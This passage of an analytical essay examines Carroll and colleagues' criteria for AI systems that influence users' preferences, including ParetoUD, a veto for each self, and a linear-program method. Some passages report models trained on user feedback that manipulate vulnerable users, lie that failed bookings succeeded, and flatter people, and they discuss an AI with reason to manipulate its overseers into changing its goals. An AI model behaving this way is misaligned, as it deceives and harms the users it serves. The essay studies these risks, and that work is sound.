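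Which criterion a chatbot's training resembles depends on what counts as a step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. If each word or word fragment is a step, RLHF resembles final reward, because the rater judges the response after reading all of it. This also assumes that raters begin every response in the same initial state. If each turn of the conversation is a step, standard RLHF resembles myopic reward, because it optimises only the next response. Learning a user's preferences once and then training a chatbot on long simulated conversations would be closer to initial reward.

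If the three assumptions fail, the learned reward function will mix the scores of many people in many states. Carroll and colleagues compare this to privileged reward, except that nobody chose the privileged function. They see little reason to expect the mixture to strike the right balance by accident.

These matches suggest that models trained on users' approval will learn to win it by flattery or manipulation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model, on feedback from simulated users in conversations of one or two turns. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of the users in therapy-style conversations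 rewarded harmful advice, it learned to recognise them and treated the rest appropriately. Using a second model to filter out harmful training examples stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all. Larger models, of up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. The experiment shows that such training can produce manipulation, but because the users were simulated, it can't show how common the problem is. Williams and colleagues also describe most of this behaviour as exploiting flaws in users' feedback rather than changing what users want, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about preference change.

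The evidence from real users is milder. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly to attract heart-shaped "Love" reactions, and compared them on at least a million live prompts each. A small weight on these reactions raised their rate by 9.7% and a larger weight raised it by 28%, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The chatbot became more "bubbly", and with too much of this training it began to end messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings,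 which probably amplified the problem, and the small group of users who tried it before release had seemed to like it. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings as Meta's comparison does for hearts. OpenAI first said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025), the weakness that the clickbait example attributes to myopic reward.

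## What the caution costs, and what it does not prevent

Carroll and colleagues' main objection to their own criterion is that it permits only inaction in many settings. One self is enough to cause this, as a short proof (not from the paper) shows. Suppose inaction is the unique best policy for one self θ. Every other policy π then has EU_θ(π) < EU_θ(π_noop), so π is not unambiguously desirable (UD) however the other selves score it, and only inaction is left.

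The proof explains most of the results Carroll and colleagues report for ParetoUD. The last row is about Charlie, who drinks too little water.

| Example | What ParetoUD selects | Self who likes inaction best | The authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | Do nothing | Natural Bob | Acceptable |
| Writer's curse | Do nothing | Unhappy Derek | Acceptable |
| Clickbait | News, which counts as inaction | Disillusioned user | Acceptable |
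| Personal trainer | Do nothing | Tired Diana | Roughly acceptable |
| Dehydration | Make Charlie anxious enough to drink more | None | Hard to assess |

Inaction can also be the only option ParetoUD allows, even when no self likes it best. Suppose a music app can play quiet music, play dance music or stay silent. Compared with silence, calm Sam gains 1 point from each quiet song and loses 2 from each dance song, while lively Sam gains 1 from each dance song and loses 2 from each quiet one. If the app plays p quiet songs and q dance songs in expectation, calm Sam's total changes by p − 2q and lively Sam's by q − 2p. These changes add up to −(p + q), so at least one self loses unless the app stays silent. ParetoUD also rules out matching the music to Sam's mood, because each self scores the songs that play while he is in the other mood too.

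If each self instead gained 2 points from its favourite music and lost 1 from the other kind, an equal mixture would benefit both, and ParetoUD would require the app to play music. In general, ParetoUD allows the AI to make some self better off than under inaction exactly when some policy dominates inaction. This makes precise a remark by Carroll and colleagues that disagreement between selves has to be "limited" before the AI can act.

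Kanwal and Tran go further and argue that ParetoUD is trivial because inaction always satisfies it. This is mistaken because inaction, though always UD, is not always efficient, as Taylor's case showed. Their practical worry that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real settings doesn't depend on this mistake.

### The price of a veto

In the personal trainer example, ParetoUD forbids nudging Diana if her tired self objects, however slightly. If tired Diana scored a nudge at 9.9 and being left alone at 10, while energised Diana scored a nudge at a million, ParetoUD would still forbid it. Carroll and colleagues consider this roughly acceptable, since Diana may have good reason to want to be left alone and overriding her could be paternalistic.

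Readers may want to protect Bob but nudge Diana. For this case, Carroll and colleagues imagine a single DR-MDP that starts at random in either situation. Any rule based only on the mathematics will get one of the two wrong by those readers' judgment. A designer could write a separate rule for each of these toy cases, but that is much harder for a social media platform, whose choices may influence a user's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once.

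Carroll and colleagues reply that if a system has no unambiguously good action available, its developers should perhaps ask whether to build it at all. That is a good answer for a system that can only turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It is less convincing for a trainer, since people often hire one to push them when they don't feel like exercising. Someone still has to judge whether Diana's reluctance when she is tired should count against the product, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements are hard to avoid.

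Pettigrew's test for nudges uses a weighted average instead of a veto, and his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves* applies such an average to people's own choices. Suppose Diana's trainer must nudge her either at every step or never, and the weights stay fixed. If it never nudges her, only tired Diana exists, and each step is worth 10. If it always nudges her, and tired Diana has weight w, each step is worth −100w + 100(1 − w), or 100 − 200w. Always nudging therefore scores higher if w is below 0.45. The same threshold applies to Bob, but a designer could match both intuitions by giving natural Bob a weight of 0.9 and tired Diana a weight of 0.3.

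Preventing manipulation therefore depends on the weights, because the mathematical structure cannot do it. But equal weights reward manipulation. Goldstein's draft *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* shows this by applying Pettigrew's theory to an AI's own goals. The AI can keep making paperclips, which is worth 1,000 points by its present goal, or switch to the goal of making staples. Switching is worth 500 points by the old goal and 5,000 by the new one. The average is 2,750, which is more than 1,000, so the AI has a reason to switch, or to manipulate people into switching it.

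Pettigrew's remedy, which Goldstein quotes, is to give more weight to selves whose values are closer to the current self's. That would protect Bob, because influenced Bob's scores are far from natural Bob's. But energised Diana's scores are exactly as far from tired Diana's, so she would lose her nudges too.

Carroll and colleagues also doubt that a person's weights can be cleanly separated from their utilities. Natural Bob's scores may already reflect how much he cares about the happiness of a future Bob who believes conspiracy theories. Adding a weight for that future self could then count the same concern twice. ParetoUD avoids these problems by using no weights, but without them it can't treat Diana differently from Bob.

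### Worse off than what?

The veto protects people only relative to inaction, and someone has to decide what inaction means. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues define it as serving news, because they expect an upvote-based recommender to do that by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

Suppose the default were clickbait instead. The user who still trusts the system scores clickbait above news at every step, so constant clickbait is her unique favourite policy. It would also be the inaction policy, so by the proof above, no other policy would satisfy ParetoUD. The system would have to keep serving clickbait, even though the disillusioned user would rather have news.

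The case for UD rests on a comparison with the system not existing, which is hard to define for a news recommender. Studies of how social media algorithms amplify content also have to choose a baseline. According to Carroll and colleagues, the most common is a reverse chronological feed, but some studies use a different recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all. If a company chose its current algorithm as the baseline, the veto would protect that algorithm's existing harms. Carroll and colleagues respond that designers should be even more careful about influence when inaction is especially hard to define.

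Even with a sensible baseline, UD compares only expected totals. Suppose every self gains 2 points from a piece of advice with probability 99% and loses 100 with probability 1%. The expected gain is 0.98, so the advice is UD, although one person in a hundred will be badly harmed. The veto would apply only if the loss were more than about 200 points.

Because ParetoUD compares totals, it can also allow a loss that comes late. If a self gains 5 points in the first week and loses 4 in the second, it is still 1 point better off than if the AI had done nothing throughout. ParetoUD may therefore let the AI continue into the second week for the benefit of another self, even though the first self would be better off if the AI stopped after the first week. ParetoUD guarantees only that no self expects to regret the whole policy, which is weaker than a right to quit partway through.

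### Who gets a veto

Every reachable self has a veto, including selves that only manipulation would create. Suppose Taylor's AI could also use a campaign of persuasion to turn Taylor into a recluse, which all of Taylor's other selves would hate. The recluse gives staying stuck a score of 0 and either career a score of −1. Even if the AI never runs the campaign, its ability to do so makes the recluse reachable, so the recluse vetoes both careers and Taylor stays stuck.

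Oddly, a more capable AI may have far fewer permissible ways to help, because an AI that can persuade people of almost anything could change a person into far more possible selves than a less persuasive one could. Its designers could remove its manipulative actions, or exclude from consideration the selves that only manipulation would produce. Either way, they would have to decide which kinds of influence are illegitimate, which ParetoUD was meant to make unnecessary.

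Adding a self never enlarges the set of UD policies, because it adds a condition. Its effect on the set of ParetoUD policies is less predictable because, as Carroll and colleagues note, an extra self also weakens the efficiency condition. If only stuck Taylor and Taylor the cook counted, cooking would dominate teaching, since stuck Taylor is indifferent and the cook prefers cooking. Once Taylor the teacher counts too, both careers pass.

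Adding an idealised self who is well informed and wants Diana to exercise would not be enough to get the nudge approved. Carroll and colleagues discuss adding unreachable selves of this kind, but the new self would only get a veto of her own and could not overrule tired Diana's. The nudge can pass only if tired Diana's scores change or if she stops counting as a separate self, perhaps because the reward-learning method treats her tiredness as a passing mood. The most important decision about Diana may therefore come before anyone applies ParetoUD.

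### Influence that no self vetoes

Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks one. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can do nothing, or it can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three or four units. His score combines his disappointment at missing his target with a penalty for how much he worries.

At first, Charlie scores his day at −1 because he falls one unit short of the two he wants to drink. If the AI persuades him to aim for three, he drinks two. His original self scores that at 0, but his anxious self scores it at −5. Under real-time reward, the AI would leave him alone, while ParetoUD selects the milder campaign to make him anxious. Carroll and colleagues say this result is hard to assess.

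The veto fails here because UD compares anxious Charlie's score for drinking two units with his own score for drinking one, and he prefers two because he is aiming for three. If his worry lowers both scores equally, it doesn't change which he prefers. UD never compares his −5 with the −1 that Charlie would have experienced had the AI left him alone, because those scores belong to different selves.

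Whether the stronger campaign also passes depends on how original Charlie feels about drinking three units when he wants two. If one unit too many is as bad as one too few, he is indifferent between the campaign and inaction, which is enough for UD. The campaign would also satisfy ParetoUD, because both anxious selves like it best. If one unit too many is worse, original Charlie prefers inaction and the campaign fails. Carroll and colleagues list only the milder campaign. Since they show the least desirable policy when several are optimal, the stronger one presumably fails in their version.

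Original Charlie might well object to being frightened, regardless of the effect on his water intake, but he can express that objection only through his scores for the AI's actions or their results. For example, if he took off 2 points for each day of alarming messages, the milder campaign would give him −2 instead of −1, and he would veto it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that reward functions could also score changes from one self to another. Alternatively, if the state of the world included enough information to reveal Charlie's anxiety, every self could score the anxiety directly.

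Kanwal and Tran want such preferences to be explicit constraints. In their proposal, the AI maximises an estimate of the person's true well-being, subject to limits on how it may change them. One limit caps the conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another caps how dissatisfied the person would be when looking back at the end. The second limit would not protect Bob, who would look back on his conversion with approval, so the separate bounds on manipulation that they also propose would be needed. Someone has to set a tolerance for each limit, and the AI still needs an estimate of true well-being. The proposal could allow much more help than ParetoUD, but it depends on these judgements, which ParetoUD is meant to avoid.

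### Learning the scores and finding a policy

All of these results assume that the designer knows every self's scores. Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to learn them. The designer would group many people by cognitive state, apply a reward-learning method to each group, and estimate from behavioural records how people move between states. Bob's designer could then ask existing conspiracy theorists for their scores instead of turning Bob into one. This approach relies on much the same assumptions as the earlier matches between training methods and criteria, and also requires people in the same state to have the same scores.

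Because each self has a veto, one error in these estimates can block a good policy. Suppose a policy would slightly benefit each of twenty selves, and each estimate independently has a 5% chance of showing a loss instead. The chance that all twenty estimates are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the designer would wrongly reject the policy almost two times in three. Errors in the other direction would let harmful policies through. Noise can also create spurious selves. A method that treated every changed answer in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study as a new self would add a veto for each one.

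A deeper objection is that a self's values may not fit into a single score. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Carroll co-wrote, argues that utility functions don't account for the possibility that some human values are incommensurable, meaning they can't be ranked on a common scale. A self who cannot rank more freedom against more security may be unable to say whether a policy is at least as good as inaction. ParetoUD becomes even more conservative if such a self has a veto, but otherwise the AI may act without that self's approval.

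Carroll and colleagues don't provide an algorithm for ParetoUD. They expect ParetoUD and final reward to be the hardest of their criteria to optimise, and they think ParetoUD may be too conservative for anyone to want to use in practice. But in a small DR-MDP with known scores and transitions, finding a ParetoUD policy is straightforward. The following method, which is not from the paper, adapts a standard technique for constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximises one total while keeping others above fixed limits.

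Let xₜ(s, θ, a) be the probability that, at step t, the world is in state s, the person is in cognitive state θ and the AI takes action a. Let r_φ(s, θ, a) be the score that self φ expects to give that step, averaged over the possible next states. Each self's expected utility is then a linear function of these probabilities:

EU_φ(x) = Σₜ Σ_{s,θ,a} xₜ(s, θ, a) · r_φ(s, θ, a).

The designer picks a positive weight w_φ for each self and maximises Σ_φ w_φ EU_φ(x) under these constraints:

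- EU_φ(x) ≥ EU_φ(π_noop) for every self φ.
- At step 0, all the probability is on the actual starting state of the world and the person.
- At each later step, Σₐ xₜ₊₁(s′, θ′, a) = Σ_{s,θ,a} T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) · xₜ(s, θ, a), so the probabilities follow the transition function.
- No probability is negative.

This is a linear program, which standard software can solve. The policy takes action a in situation (s, θ) at step t with probability xₜ(s, θ, a) divided by the sum of xₜ(s, θ, b) over all actions b. (If that sum is zero, the situation never arises, so the choice of action doesn't matter.) The first constraint makes the solution UD, so no choice of weights can override a veto. The solution is also efficient, by the same argument about weighted sums that showed a ParetoUD policy always exists.

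The program has one variable for each combination of step, state of the world, cognitive state and action. Bob's example has 12 variables over three steps, and the only solution is never to influence him. For a chatbot whose state includes the whole conversation so far, the program would be far too large to solve exactly. The designer would have to approximate, and even a small error could create or remove a veto.
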